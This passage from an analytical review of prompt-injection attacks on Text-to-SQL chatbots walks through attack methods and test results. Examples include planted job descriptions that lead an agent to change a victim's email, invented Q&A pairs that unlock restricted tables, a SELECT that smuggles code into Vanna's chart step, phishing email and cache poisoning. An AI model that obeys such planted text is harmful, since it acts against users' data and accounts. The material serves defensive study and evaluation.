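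A check on the finished query could catch this only if it got the logged-in user's ID from the website instead of the model.

### Instructions in a job description

In the two indirect attacks, the attacker posted a job and waited for someone else to ask the chatbot about it. The first planted description began with the label that LangChain's script uses for an answer, then instructed the model to disregard everything earlier and report that there were no job postings. When another user asked for the descriptions of all jobs, the chain fetched the planted text along with the genuine descriptions and answered that there were none. The attack did not change the database.

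This attack succeeded in every run on the chain but in only 60% of runs on the agent. When it failed, the agent either left out the planted posting or listed it with the others. The researchers do not explain the difference. It may be because the planted text imitated the chain's label for an answer, and the agent's script uses slightly different labels.

The second attack, RI.2, requires several queries. The attacker's goal was to replace a victim's email address with their own, which would let them reset the password and take over the account. The description in the planted posting imitated the lines in which an agent records its reasoning and final answer, so the user's question appeared to have been answered. The description then included a new question with instructions to change the victim's address, answer the original question again and leave the planted posting out of the answer.

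The agent first fetched the job descriptions, as the user had asked. After reading the planted one, it ran an `UPDATE` statement on the victim's record, fetched the descriptions again and listed only the two genuine jobs, so the user saw a normal answer. A chain is immune to this attack because it runs only one query.

### The same attacks on seven models

After testing GPT-3.5, Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on six other models: GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2 and three smaller open models, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Guanaco and Tulu were too unreliable to run an agent because they called tools that did not exist or put queries in the wrong place. On a chain, both were vulnerable to every attack the researchers could test.

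The other five models could run both a chain and an agent, and the attacks mostly succeeded on all of them. The main exception was the attack with several queries, in which PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the victim's email address but then either revealed the attack in their answer or kept repeating the update without answering. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions rather than to either model detecting the attack.

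The preprint is inconsistent about which attack the researchers could not reproduce on GPT-4. They name RD.2, the impersonation attack, in the text but mark RI.2 in the results table. The table is probably right, because the next sentences in the text concern changing a victim's email address, which only RI.2 does. Elsewhere in the preprint, they also list RD.2 as an indirect attack, apparently making the same slip. However, the ICSE version reports that RI.2 succeeded on GPT-4 as well.

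GPT-4 was the hardest model to manipulate and required complex prompts. These confused most of the other models, so the researchers had to simplify them. The replication therefore shows that an attacker can succeed by adapting the prompt to the model, but not that one prompt works on every model. It also gives no success rates for individual models, so we can't tell how much safer GPT-4 was.

### Four defences against seven attacks

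To test defences, the researchers added a chatbot to an existing online shop application, set up as a bookshop with about 212,000 books and two million reviews. All seven attacks worked there too, with the planted text in a book review. They then tried the attacks again with four defences:

| Attack | Restricted permissions | Query rewriting | Preloaded data | Second model as guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
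| U.1 Delete a table | Stopped | | | |
| U.2 Change a record | Stopped | | | |
| U.3 Copy out a table | | Stopped | Stopped | |
| RD.1 Change data despite a ban | Stopped | | | |
| RD.2 Read another user's data | | Stopped | Stopped | |
| RI.1 Falsify an answer | | | | Stopped |
| RI.2 Change a record through planted text | Stopped | | | Stopped |

Restricted permissions stopped every attack that changed data. The developer gives the chatbot its own read-only database account, while the rest of the website keeps the original one. The forged record of success then fails, because the database rejects the forbidden statement even though the model writes it. But the read-only account can still read other people's email addresses.

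Preloading deals with some of those reads. Before the user asks anything, the software fetches the user's data and puts it in the prompt, so the model can answer personal questions without querying the database. This is practical only for small amounts of data, since a longer prompt costs more and takes longer to process. The chatbot then no longer needs to query the table of users, but it still can unless the developer also removes its access to that table.

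The broadest defence covers only four of the seven attacks. According to the matrix, covering all seven requires at least three defences: restricted permissions, the guard, and either query rewriting or preloading. Only the guard stops the falsified answer, but it is itself a language model that reads the attacker's text. The other defences have nothing to block in that attack, because an authorised user asks a reasonable question and the model writes a correct query for data that the user is allowed to see.

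The ICSE version replaces restricted permissions with a check that allows only `SELECT` statements, which stops the same four attacks. The researchers made this change because they had packaged their defences as a LangChain extension, LangShield, and an extension cannot set permissions inside the database. They still recommend restricting permissions.

### How query rewriting works

Of the four defences, only query rewriting lets the model write a query freely and then limits which rows the query can reach. The developer lists the tables with sensitive data and gives a condition for each, such as "only the row of the logged-in user". When a generated query uses one of these tables, the software replaces the table's name with a subquery that applies the condition.

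Suppose O'Brien, customer 31 in the teapot shop, logs in and asks for every customer's email address. The model complies:

```sql
SELECT email FROM customers;
```

Before the query reaches the database, the software rewrites it:

```sql
SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = 31
) AS own_row;
```

The inner query selects O'Brien's row, and the outer one, which is the model's query, can only search within that. O'Brien receives one email address, his own. If he instead claims to be customer 32, the model may write a query for that customer, and the software rewrites it in the same way:

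```sql
SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = 31
) AS own_row
WHERE id = 32;
```

The inner query returns only one row, and its ID is not 32, so the result is empty. The number 31 comes from the website's login, and nothing O'Brien types can change it. Even if the model treats him as someone else, customer 32 is not harmed.

Pedro and colleagues borrowed the idea of rewriting queries from database views, which are stored queries that users can treat as tables. Rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average, too little to notice in a chatbot. The method depends on the developer listing every sensitive table and on the software finding every mention of one in a complicated query. The researchers leave it to future work to ensure the method has no gaps. Rewriting can also produce wrong answers to legitimate questions. If O'Brien asks how many customers the shop has, the database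 counts only the rows it is allowed to use and returns 1.

### A second model as guard

The guard has no access to the database. It only checks the returned rows for an attack before the main model reads them. If it finds one, the software stops. By then the first statement has already run, so the guard can't prevent a direct attack such as deleting a table. It can stop RI.2 because the agent attempts the harmful update only after reading the planted text.

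This guard was the slowest defence in the preprint, at about 0.4 seconds per check. Without it, the bookshop's chatbot took 1.6 to 5.2 seconds to answer a question. The guard added 8% to 20% to that time.

Pedro and colleagues later tested three versions of the guard on 60 planted prompts. GPT-3.5 detected 55% of the attacks when it saw only the returned rows, 88% when it also received the user's question, and 100% when it had to write down a thought about the rows before deciding. The additions did not help GPT-4, which scored 98%, 95% and 93%, though the drop from 98% to 93% is only three more missed attacks. Rebuff, a general-purpose detector of prompt injection, caught about 80% with either model. The researchers think it did worse partly because its instructions do not mention SQL.

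The best version raised no false alarms on 150 harmless query results that the researchers had generated with GPT-4. It detected 99.55% of a larger set of 1,120 malicious prompts, missing about five.

These results probably overstate how well the guard works. The people who wrote the 60 prompts were attacking applications without a guard, so they had no reason to disguise anything from one. The researchers also chose the version of the guard that scored best of three on those same prompts. Many of the prompts in the larger set were existing ones reworded by language models. An attacker who knew about the guard could write part of the planted text to manipulate it, and the researchers call the guard a partial mitigation that is still vulnerable to injection.

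The ICSE version speeds up the guard by running a small detection model first and calling the large one only if the small one finds nothing. The researchers report a delay of 0.43 seconds per check, based on a total of 64 seconds for the 60 malicious prompts. But that total works out to just over one second per prompt. Dividing it by 150, the number of harmless results, gives 0.43, so the true delay is uncertain.

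### Attacks on existing applications

For the ICSE version, the researchers also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications that use a model to generate SQL. The analysts practised on the job site and then had up to three hours for each application. They worked on local copies to avoid harming real users.

Some attacks did not apply to some applications. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 remaining combinations of attack, application and model. The only failure was the multi-query attack on one application running GPT-3.5. The analysts described that attack as the hardest in general, partly because some applications cut off long query results, which limited how much text an attacker could plant.

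The attacks that did not apply are more informative than the one that failed. Dataherald, one of the five applications, blocks all write statements in its code, which ruled out both attacks that change data. Another, Na2SQL, runs exactly one query per question, so planted text could not trigger a second query. Both protections came from how the developers built the software, not from the prompt's wording or the choice of model. None of the five applications restricted which data each user could read, so the researchers did not test the impersonation attack.

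The researchers also tried to automate the analysts' work. They trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on variations of prompts collected from attacks on the job site, and gave it 40 attempts at each of the 23 combinations. It succeeded in 9 of the 11 combinations with GPT-3.5 but only 2 of the 12 with GPT-4. GPT-4 was clearly more resistant to mass-produced prompts, but it gave little protection against two analysts with an afternoon to write their own.

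The researchers first recommend that developers avoid having a model write SQL at all if parameterised queries or a fixed set of functions would do. If the model must write SQL, they recommend giving it only the permissions it needs, checking and rewriting its queries, and keeping sensitive data in tables or databases it cannot reach.

### What newer models do

The models in both versions of the study are now several generations old. In August 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reported that techniques similar to those of Pedro and colleagues had failed on newer models, and that simply telling a model to ignore earlier instructions no longer reliably changed its behaviour. Their short passage on this gives no figures, and they did not try to improve the prompts. Pedro and colleagues had to adapt their prompts to each model, so the fact that the old prompts failed does not show that the pattern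 behind them has stopped working.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian themselves measured a different attack, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an internal address that outsiders can't reach. Their test application, TicketOracle, answers questions about concerts. Its model has one tool, which fetches web addresses, and there is no technical limit on which addresses it can choose. The job site's database was similarly open, so both experiments test how well a model protects a system that has no safeguards of its own.

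In April 2026, they tried four direct attacks on each of seven models, ten times each. The attacks looked for running services, read private user records, and deleted data with or without a visible confirmation. The prompt had no rules against any of this. They also planted a concert review that instructed the model to fetch a private address, and tested it both without rules and with a written list of permitted addresses:

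| Model | Direct attacks, no rules (of 40) | Planted review, no rules (of 10) | Planted review, written rules (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack, even without the written rules. With the rules, all seven models resisted every direct attack, a much better result than GPT-3.5's in 2023. However, the planted review still succeeded every time on Llama 3.3. In it, a stranger claimed that the list of permitted addresses had been extended, and the model accepted this, much as GPT-3.5 had accepted a new user ID from the person asking the question.

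Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest that the rules made Llama more vulnerable, because its score rose from six to ten. But they added the false claim about the list to the review only in the version with rules, so the stronger attack may explain the rise. The ten trials were also not independent, because they took place in a single conversation where each model could see what it had done before. Claude's refusals became shorter as the trials went on, and a model that had complied once would then have seen a real record of its own compliance, similar to the one that Pedro and colleagues forged.

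A developer who uses one of the stronger models today is probably much safer from the attacks of 2023. But when the same application ran on seven different models, the number of successful direct attacks ranged from none to all 40, depending on the model. A company that switched to a cheaper model could lose its protection without changing any code. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian accept that a model's own resistance to attacks may make some checks on SQL partly redundant, but they advise against treating that resistance as a guarantee. They recommend running generated SQL through read-only accounts, limiting it to a list of permitted tables and checking the structure of each query.

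### From a question to running code: the Vanna flaw

Read-only accounts and checks on SQL protect the database, but a Text-to-SQL pipeline may also pass the attacker's text to something other than the database. In *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), the software company JFrog describes such a flaw (CVE-2024-5565) in Vanna, a Python library that turns questions into SQL. The flaw let someone who could only ask Vanna a question run their own code on the computer hosting it.

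The cause was Vanna's chart feature. After running a query, the library called a language model a second time to write Python code for a chart of the result. The prompt for this call contained the user's question and the SQL from the first call. Vanna then ran whatever code the model returned. According to JFrog's advisory *JFSA-2024-001034449* (2024), charts were on by default.

JFrog's researchers first tried a plain override. It asked the model to laugh, and the model did, but the reply was not valid SQL, so the database returned an error and the process stopped before the chart stage. The attacker's text therefore had to reach the second model inside a working query. SQL makes this easy, because a query can return a fixed piece of text without reading any table:

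```sql
SELECT 'Blue teapot';
```

In the attack, the fixed text was an instruction to the second model, which wrote the chart code. The first model produced the query as requested, and the database ran it without error. The second model then followed the instruction in its prompt and added the attacker's code to the chart code, and Vanna executed both. As a demonstration, the researchers made the computer list the files in its current folder.

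Most of the defences in Pedro and colleagues' matrix would not have stopped this. The statement is a `SELECT`, so a read-only account or a check for write statements would let it through. It names no table, so query rewriting would have nothing to replace. A guard might detect the instruction in the returned text, but the second model would also receive that instruction through the question and the query. McHugh and colleagues classify the flaw as code injection, separately from their hybrid threats, which include SQL injection through prompts, even though this attack had to pass through the database to work.

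JFrog rated the flaw's severity 8.1 out of 10 and advised developers to turn off charts for questions from outside. Another researcher, Tong Liu, had found the same flaw independently. Vanna's maintainer responded by publishing a *Hardening Guide*, which explains that the default settings are meant for personal use and quick trials, and warns that the library can generate any SQL. The guide recommends a read-only database user and, where necessary, row-level security, which makes the database limit the rows each user can see. For the chart code, it recommends either a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code can do little damage, or replacing the chart function with one that returns nothing, as SC Media reported.

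That advice protects only developers who read it and change the defaults. In March 2026, nearly two years later, the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE listed two more vulnerabilities in Vanna, affecting versions up to 2.0.2. *CVE-2026-4511* (INCIBE, 2026) allows code execution in the library's legacy module, and *CVE-2026-4513* (INCIBE, 2026) allows SQL injection through the function that receives the user's question. Both are rated 6.3 on the older version of the severity scale, and exploits for both are public. According to both entries, the vendor did not respond when notified.

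## The Potsdam experiment: three filters tested alone and together

While Pedro and colleagues recorded which defences stopped which attacks, Motlagh and colleagues measured how often filters recognise attacks. In May 2026 they reported tests of three filters for a Text-to-SQL pipeline, alone, in pairs and all together, on their five categories of attack. Two of the filters together recognised every combination attack, although each missed some on its own. The published scores suggest that this result is based on only about 19 prompts.

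### The pipeline and its filters

The test application answers questions about flights. OpenAI's GPT-4o translates each question into SQL, and a MySQL database runs the statement under the root account, which has every permission. GPT-4o's only instruction is to translate whatever it receives. Neither the prompt nor the database permissions offer any protection, so the three filters are the only defense.

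The input filter converts the question to lower case and compares it with a list of words, including "update", "delete", "drop" and "ignore". It also looks for characters that are common in SQL injection, such as quotation marks and semicolons. It then gives the question a risk label and passes it on.

The detector is a version of Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft language model small enough to run without a graphics card. The researchers trained it further on 1,700 records from two public collections, one of SQL injection commands and one of conversations between airline customers and agents. According to the model description in AlphaNeural's *SQL injection analysis*, the detector receives only the user's text. Its instructions are to convert this text into SQL and look for five kinds of unsafe command, such as changes to the database or requests for technical details about the server. But it has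 to reply with a single digit, so it can't write out the SQL before deciding. This may make it less accurate, since Pedro and colleagues' GPT-3.5 guard did better when it had to write down a thought first.

The SQL check examines GPT-4o's statement before the database runs it. It allows only certain characters and rejects any statement that contains a banned word. The researchers based the word list on sqlmap, an open-source tool that finds and exploits SQL injection flaws. Most of the words belong to commands that change data or permissions, but the list also includes "join", "group" and "by", which are common in harmless queries.

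### Four ways to score a filter

Suppose the teapot shop tests a filter on 10 attacks and 100 ordinary questions. The filter flags 8 of the attacks, but also 8 of the ordinary questions.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Flagged attacks ÷ all attacks | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| Precision | Flagged attacks ÷ everything flagged | 8 ÷ 16 = 50% |
| False-positive rate | Flagged ordinary questions ÷ all ordinary questions | 8 ÷ 100 = 8% |
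| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 62% |

F1 combines recall and precision into one number, which is low if either is low. On a test made up mostly of ordinary questions, a filter that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, so its F1 is low.

F1 also depends on what share of the test prompts are attacks. If the shop repeats the test with 1,000 ordinary questions instead of 100, the same filter will flag about 80 of them. Its recall and false-positive rate stay the same, but its precision falls to 9% and its F1 score to 16%. F1 scores are therefore comparable only between tests with a similar share of attacks.

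### Each filter alone

Motlagh and colleagues report these F1 scores for the individual filters, along with a false-positive rate for each:

| Attack category | Input filter | Detector | SQL check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct SQL injection | 6.90% | 96.30% | 88.00% |
| Completion | 0.00% | 96.97% | 98.00% |
| Obfuscation | 0.00% | 91.89% | 91.89% |
| Ignore | 55.00% | 98.48% | 97.96% |
| Combination | 9.08% | 81.25% | 94.44% |
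| *False-positive rate* | 2.20% | 2.70% | 0.00% |

The input filter did badly because it can only match words that the attacker typed. The researchers' sample obfuscated prompt asks for table names in English and uses none of the filter's known keywords. Their sample completion prompt, a fragment of SQL, contains several characters the filter treats as suspicious. The filter still scored zero in that category, so these characters apparently affected only the risk label and did not count as a detection.

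The filter did best on ignore attacks because "ignore" is on its list, but even there the researchers put its recall at just 39%. An attacker can give the same order with a different verb. The researchers' sample uses "override", which is not among the words they name, though it also contains "delete", which they do name.

The detector can recognise a request by its meaning, so it did much better on reworded prompts. Combination attacks were its weakest category, perhaps because of its training data. It learned from SQL injection commands and ordinary conversations about flights. The sample combination prompt asks about flights and then about the server's network details, so it resembles both.

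The SQL check receives only the finished statement, so the wording of the question matters only if it changes what GPT-4o writes. If an attacker describes a union in English, the word "union" still appears in the SQL, where the check looks for it. The check did worst on direct SQL injection, probably because an always-true condition can consist entirely of permitted words.

### How many prompts were there?

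Motlagh and colleagues describe several of these F1 scores as detection rates. For example, they write that the detector recognised 96.97% of completion attacks, but its recall appears to have been 94.12%. They do not state how many attacks they tested in each category, but the numbers can be guessed fairly confidently from the scores.

The individual scores make sense if the researchers calculated them on attack prompts alone. With no ordinary questions in the test, a filter can't raise a false alarm, so its precision is 100% and F1 depends only on recall:

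F1 = 2 × recall ÷ (1 + recall), so recall = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

For combination attacks, the detector's score of 81.25% corresponds to a recall of 68.42%, and the SQL check's 94.44% corresponds to 89.47%. The simplest fractions that match these recalls are 13 out of 19 and 17 out of 19. The researchers report the same recalls when the detector and the SQL check are each paired with the input filter, which is what we would expect if the input filter caught no attacks that the other filter missed.

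The same calculation for the other categories gives these counts:

| Attack category | Prompts | Caught by detector | Caught by SQL check | Caught by at least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct SQL injection | 28 | 26 | 22 | 28 |
| Completion | 51 | 48 | 49 | 51 |
| Obfuscation | 20 | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| Ignore | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 |
| Combination | 19 | 13 | 17 | 19 |

These counts are an inference. Twice as many combination prompts would give the same recall percentages, but the scores for pairs of filters would then imply twice as many false alarms as the researchers' false-positive rates allow. Counting the prompts in the researchers' LLM Attack Dataset, published on the research repository Zenodo, would test the inference directly.

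A few of the published figures are inconsistent. If the input filter caught one of 19 combination attacks, its F1 score should be 10%, not 9.08%. The results for all three filters together fit 20 combination prompts better than 19. On ignore attacks, the SQL check appears to have caught 96 of 100 alone but 95 when paired with the input filter, although adding a filter can't reduce the number of attacks caught. GPT-4o may have written a slightly different SQL statement the second time. The test was small, and none of these discrepancies changes its overall results.

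### Pairs of filters and all three

For the combined tests, the researchers mixed the attacks with 20, 40, 80, 120 and then 180 ordinary prompts and averaged the scores. The results for combination attacks were:

| Filters | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter + detector | 68.42% | 79.36% | 72.81% | 4.86% |
| Input filter + SQL check | 89.47% | 89.97% | 89.59% | 2.16% |
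| Detector + SQL check | 100% | 91.20% | 95.21% | 2.70% |
| All three | 100% | 84.89% | 91.41% | 4.86% |

The detector and the SQL check together detected every attack in four of the five categories and 95% of the obfuscated ones. Adding the input filter did not change recall in any category but raised the false-positive rate from 2.70% to 4.86%.

These F1 scores are not comparable with those for single filters. The detector scored 81.25% alone and 72.81% with the input filter, as if the extra filter had made it worse at finding attacks. In fact, its recall was the same. The score fell because the test for the pair included ordinary prompts, and some of them set off false alarms. The effect grows with the number of ordinary prompts:

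| Ordinary prompts | F1, input filter + detector | False alarms (inferred) | Precision (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81.25% | 0 | 100% |
| 40 | 78.79% | 1 | 93% |
| 80 | 72.22% | 4 | 76% |
| 120 | 68.42% | 6 | 68% |
| 180 | 63.41% | 9 | 59% |

The pair catches the same 13 of 19 attacks in every row, but two in five of its alarms are false when there are 180 ordinary prompts.

### Why combining detectors sometimes helps

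If the software blocks a prompt whenever either filter flags it, an attack gets through only if both filters miss it. A second filter therefore helps only by catching attacks the first one misses. Two filters that each catch 90% of attacks could catch all of them together, or still only 90% if they miss the same ones.

The SQL check alone caught 17 of the 19 combination attacks, so the pair could not have caught fewer, and it caught all 19. If the two filters' misses were unrelated, the pair would have had about a 46% chance of catching all 19, the same chance of catching 18, and about a 9% chance of catching 17. The pair had perfect recall in four categories, and unrelated misses would produce that result about one time in five. The experiment shows that the two filters do not always fail together, but it is weak evidence that they compensate for each other's weaknesses.

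Perfect recall on 19 prompts is also consistent with a substantial miss rate. A pair of filters that missed 5% of attacks would catch all 19 about 38% of the time. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts against that pair would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

The detector and the SQL check are likely to miss different attacks, because the detector examines the question and the SQL check examines the statement. A misleading question may fool the detector and still produce SQL that contains a banned word. But both could miss a plain request for data that the user should not see, such as O'Brien's email address, because neither the question nor the short `SELECT` would contain anything suspicious. Each filter missed three of the 20 obfuscated prompts, apparently including one in common.

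The input filter added false alarms without improving recall, since the detector or the SQL check also caught any attacks that it caught. The reported rates are consistent with a test set of about 185 ordinary prompts. The input filter raised four false alarms, the detector raised five, and the two together raised nine, so they evidently flagged different prompts.

The software could instead block a prompt only if both the detector and the SQL check flag it. This would eliminate the false alarms in this test, because the SQL check had none. But judging from the counts, only 11 of the 19 combination attacks triggered both filters, so recall would fall to 58%.

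### When attacks are rare

Even with a false-positive rate of 4.86%, most alarms can be false if attacks are rare. Suppose the shop's assistant receives 1,000 prompts and one of them is an attack. If all three filters are active and have perfect recall, they will flag the attack and about 49 of the 999 harmless prompts, so only about 2% of the alarms will be real.

The general formula, in which *p* is the share of prompts that are attacks, is:

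Precision = *p* × recall ÷ (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate)

The next table applies it at several rates of attack, again assuming perfect recall:

| Share of prompts that are attacks | Real alarms, all three filters | Real alarms, detector + SQL check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 70% | 80% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption. A public chatbot that people try to trick for fun might receive many more attacks, and an internal tool for a few analysts might receive almost none. In the researchers' largest test, combination attacks made up about one prompt in ten, which is probably far more than most applications would get.

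Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same calculation for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The fallacy is judging an alarm by the test's accuracy and ignoring how rare the event is. He imagined a small network with a million log entries a day, of which 20 came from intrusions. Even if the software recognised every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless entries, a third of its alarms would be false. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless entries, about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson expected that security staff would then learn to ignore the alarms.

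If the software blocks flagged prompts automatically, no one has to read the alarms, but at a false-positive rate of 4.86%, almost one in 20 legitimate questions would go unanswered. *PromptShield* (2025), which proposes a detector intended for practical use, expresses doubt that any provider would want to block even 3% of harmless use. By that standard, the detector and the SQL check together are just about acceptable, but the combination of all three filters is not. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of detectors for agents, compares recall at a stricter false-positive rate of 1%, because harmless text is much more common than attacks.

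The SQL check raised no false alarms on about 185 prompts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. At that rate, if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the check would raise around 16 false alarms for each attack.

### Which questions count as ordinary

The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts the researchers choose. The SQL check's perfect result is surprising, because its list of banned words would block many questions that people ask of a database. The shop's owner might want to know how many reviews each product has:

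```sql
SELECT products.name, COUNT(*)
FROM products
JOIN reviews ON reviews.product_id = products.id
GROUP BY products.name;
```

This harmless query contains three banned words, "join", "group" and "by". Sorting products by price would normally require "by" too. The researchers' list of permitted characters also leaves out digits and the less-than sign, so if the list is complete, the check would reject a search for products under £20. The check flagged none of the ordinary prompts in the experiment, so these were probably simple questions that needed neither a join nor sorting. At a company whose analysts ask for monthly totals by region, it would flag legitimate requests.

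A check that parses the SQL, instead of matching words, can allow a join and still reject a forbidden table.

The input filter has a similar problem with English. The owner might ask the assistant to ignore products that are out of stock, or to list customers who want an update on their order. Both requests contain a listed word, "ignore" in the first and "update" in the second. The filter would have to distinguish a request to ignore out-of-stock products from one to ignore the assistant's instructions.

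Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested seven detectors on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. One had an F1 score above 98% on the usual kind of test but wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Training detectors on more harmless examples of this kind almost eliminated false alarms on prompts written for the benchmark, but false alarms remained common on prompts from outside it. The researchers also tried every possible threshold, the score above which a detector flags a prompt. None gave any of their own trained detectors both an F1 score of at least 95% and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the outside prompts.

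Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult prompts and do not present these rates as estimates for everyday use. The shop's questions about teapots would cause fewer false alarms. Still, the result is a reason for an organisation to test a filter on its own questions, especially if its staff often write about security or databases.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) separates the effect of the choice of harmless examples from the effect of attacks being rare. It examined a detector meant to catch 80% of attacks, with two attacks in every 100 cases. When the other cases were all ordinary harmless ones, 11.7% of the detector's alarms were correct, compared with 3.9% when they were all difficult harmless ones. With a mixture, it raised about 12 false alarms for every correct one. Averaging over more tests would not help the Potsdam researchers with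 this problem if the tests all used the same simple questions.

### Fixed attacks and missing harm

The Potsdam experiment used a fixed set of attack prompts, so nobody saw which ones a filter had blocked and then wrote better ones, as an attacker could. Judging by the competition entries in Damianakis and Psounis's sample, people seem to disguise their attacks more when they face a working defence. Motlagh and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced obfuscation could get past their filters and that resisting it remains an open problem. They also assume that the system handles one SQL command at a time, but warn that obfuscation might make the model produce several.

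The scores measure detection, and a missed attack does not always cause harm. If GPT-4o misunderstood an obfuscated prompt and wrote a harmless query, the SQL check would be right to let it through, but the attack would still count as a miss. Some of the six direct SQL injections that the check apparently missed may have been such cases. The researchers do not report how many attacks produced a harmful statement without the filters, or what the database did with the statements that got through.

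The root account makes this gap more important. If an attack got past the filters and GPT-4o wrote a command to delete a table, the command would run under the root account but not under a read-only one, yet the filters' recall would be the same either way. The researchers assumed the database itself was secure and left permissions out of the experiment, so a developer can't tell from their percentages whether a better detector or a more restricted account would prevent more damage.

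All the prompts came directly from the user, and none of the three filters inspects the rows that the database returns, so the scores don't measure protection against stored prompt injection.

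## Instructions planted in database rows: the Trend Micro and Supabase demonstrations

In 2025 and 2026, the security company Trend Micro and a team called General Analysis showed how stored prompt injection can make an agent run queries that the attacker has no permission to run.

### From a support form to someone else's permissions

Suppose the teapot shop adds a support form to its website and has an agent help with the messages.

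1. A customer submits a message, and the website stores it as a row in a `tickets` table.
2. A member of staff, or a scheduled task, asks the agent to deal with the newest ticket.
3. The agent queries the table, and the software pastes the row into the agent's prompt.
4. If the message contains an instruction, the agent may follow it by writing another query, which the database runs under the agent's account.

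The attacker was only allowed to add a ticket, but by the fourth step the attacker's words determine a query that runs with the agent's permissions, which may cover every table in the shop's database. The agent is what David C calls a confused deputy. Pedro and colleagues' planted job description worked the same way.

A filter on the user's question checks only the request in the second step, "Show me the newest ticket", which is legitimate. A filter on the shop's form could miss the message too. Sean Park points out in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, a 2026 article for Trend Micro, that the message can be plain English with no code or suspicious characters. Isolating the agent from the rest of the network doesn't help, because the whole attack takes place between the agent and tools it is supposed to use. Afterwards, the logs show the agent's own account carrying out operations it has permission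 to perform.

Park also argues that role permissions help little because they control which tables an agent can reach, not which rows. That is true of ordinary table permissions, but many databases can also restrict rows. The harder problem is that the database applies its restrictions to the account that submits the query, and when the agent follows an attacker's instruction, it submits the query under its own account.

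### Trend Micro's tests on Pandora

Trend Micro built an agent called Pandora to study these attacks. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* (Park, 2025) describes tests in which Pandora answered questions using Chinook, a sample database modelled on a digital music shop. Chinook contains information about individual customers, and the researchers treated its employee records as off limits to customers.

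Pandora answers a question in four steps. A model classifies the question, using a prompt that includes the schema, and then a model translates the question into SQL. The database runs the query without involving a model, and a model summarises the returned rows. The rules about restricted tables are in the prompts for the first two steps.

In the first attack, which was direct, the attacker had an ordinary account in the name of Daan Peeters and wanted the employee records. He used prompts designed to get around the model's restrictions to get an idea of how the service worked and what the table was called. He did not need the exact wording of the hidden prompts. A plain request for the records produced an error, but a request that included several invented pairs of questions and answers worked. The questions contained Peeters's name, the answers referred to restricted tables, and the text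 kept repeating that all the data was about him. The model then treated him as authorized to read the tables.

This resembles the forged record of success that Pedro and colleagues used on LangChain, where the model also followed an invented precedent instead of an explicit rule. Pandora's rule appeared in two places, but both were instructions to a model, so the same invented examples could get past both.

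In the second attack, stored prompt injection, a customer service worker asked for a customer's purchase record. The record included text the customer had written, perhaps as feedback or delivery instructions, which contained instructions for the model to write an email instead of a summary. The email imitated an internal IT security notice, with a link that looked genuine but led to a malicious site. If the service can send email, as many can, it then sends the message to the worker's colleagues.

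The damage in this attack came from the email function, which is separate from the database. The SQL was harmless and did what the worker had asked for, so a check on the generated statement would have been right to approve it, and a read-only account would not have prevented the attack.

### Poisoning a search by meaning

The third weakness concerns vector stores, which let software search by meaning instead of by exact words. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A common way to compare two vectors, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

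similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, and lower the further apart they point.

In Park's example, the system stores documents with a title and content. When a new document arrives, the system calculates a vector for the title and caches it with the title and content. When someone later asks about a similar title, the system finds the cached entry and passes its content to the model for a summary.

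An attacker can exploit this by submitting a document with an ordinary title and an instruction in the content. In the teapot shop, the title might be "How to clean a teapot". If a customer asked about washing a teapot, the system would retrieve the attacker's document despite the different wording. Since the vector encodes only the title, the attacker can choose a title that matches as many questions as possible and put anything in the content.

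The entry stays in the cache, so one document can affect many users. Deleting the original post might not stop this, since the cache has its own copy.

Park recommends cleaning input, detecting the user's intent and controlling access strictly. The first two are of limited use against the stored attacks unless the developer applies them to text entering or leaving the database, as well as to the user's question. Access control would help most with the employee records, because a database account without access to that table can't read it, even if the model has been misled about Daan Peeters. Park's summary gives a worked example of each weakness and no success rates, so it shows that the attacks are possible on a design like Pandora's but not how reliably they work.

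### A support ticket that encrypted a customer table

In 2026, Trend Micro's researchers, now publishing as TrendAI, tested how a planted ticket could affect an agent with write access. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes three laboratory cases, one of which imitates ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key.

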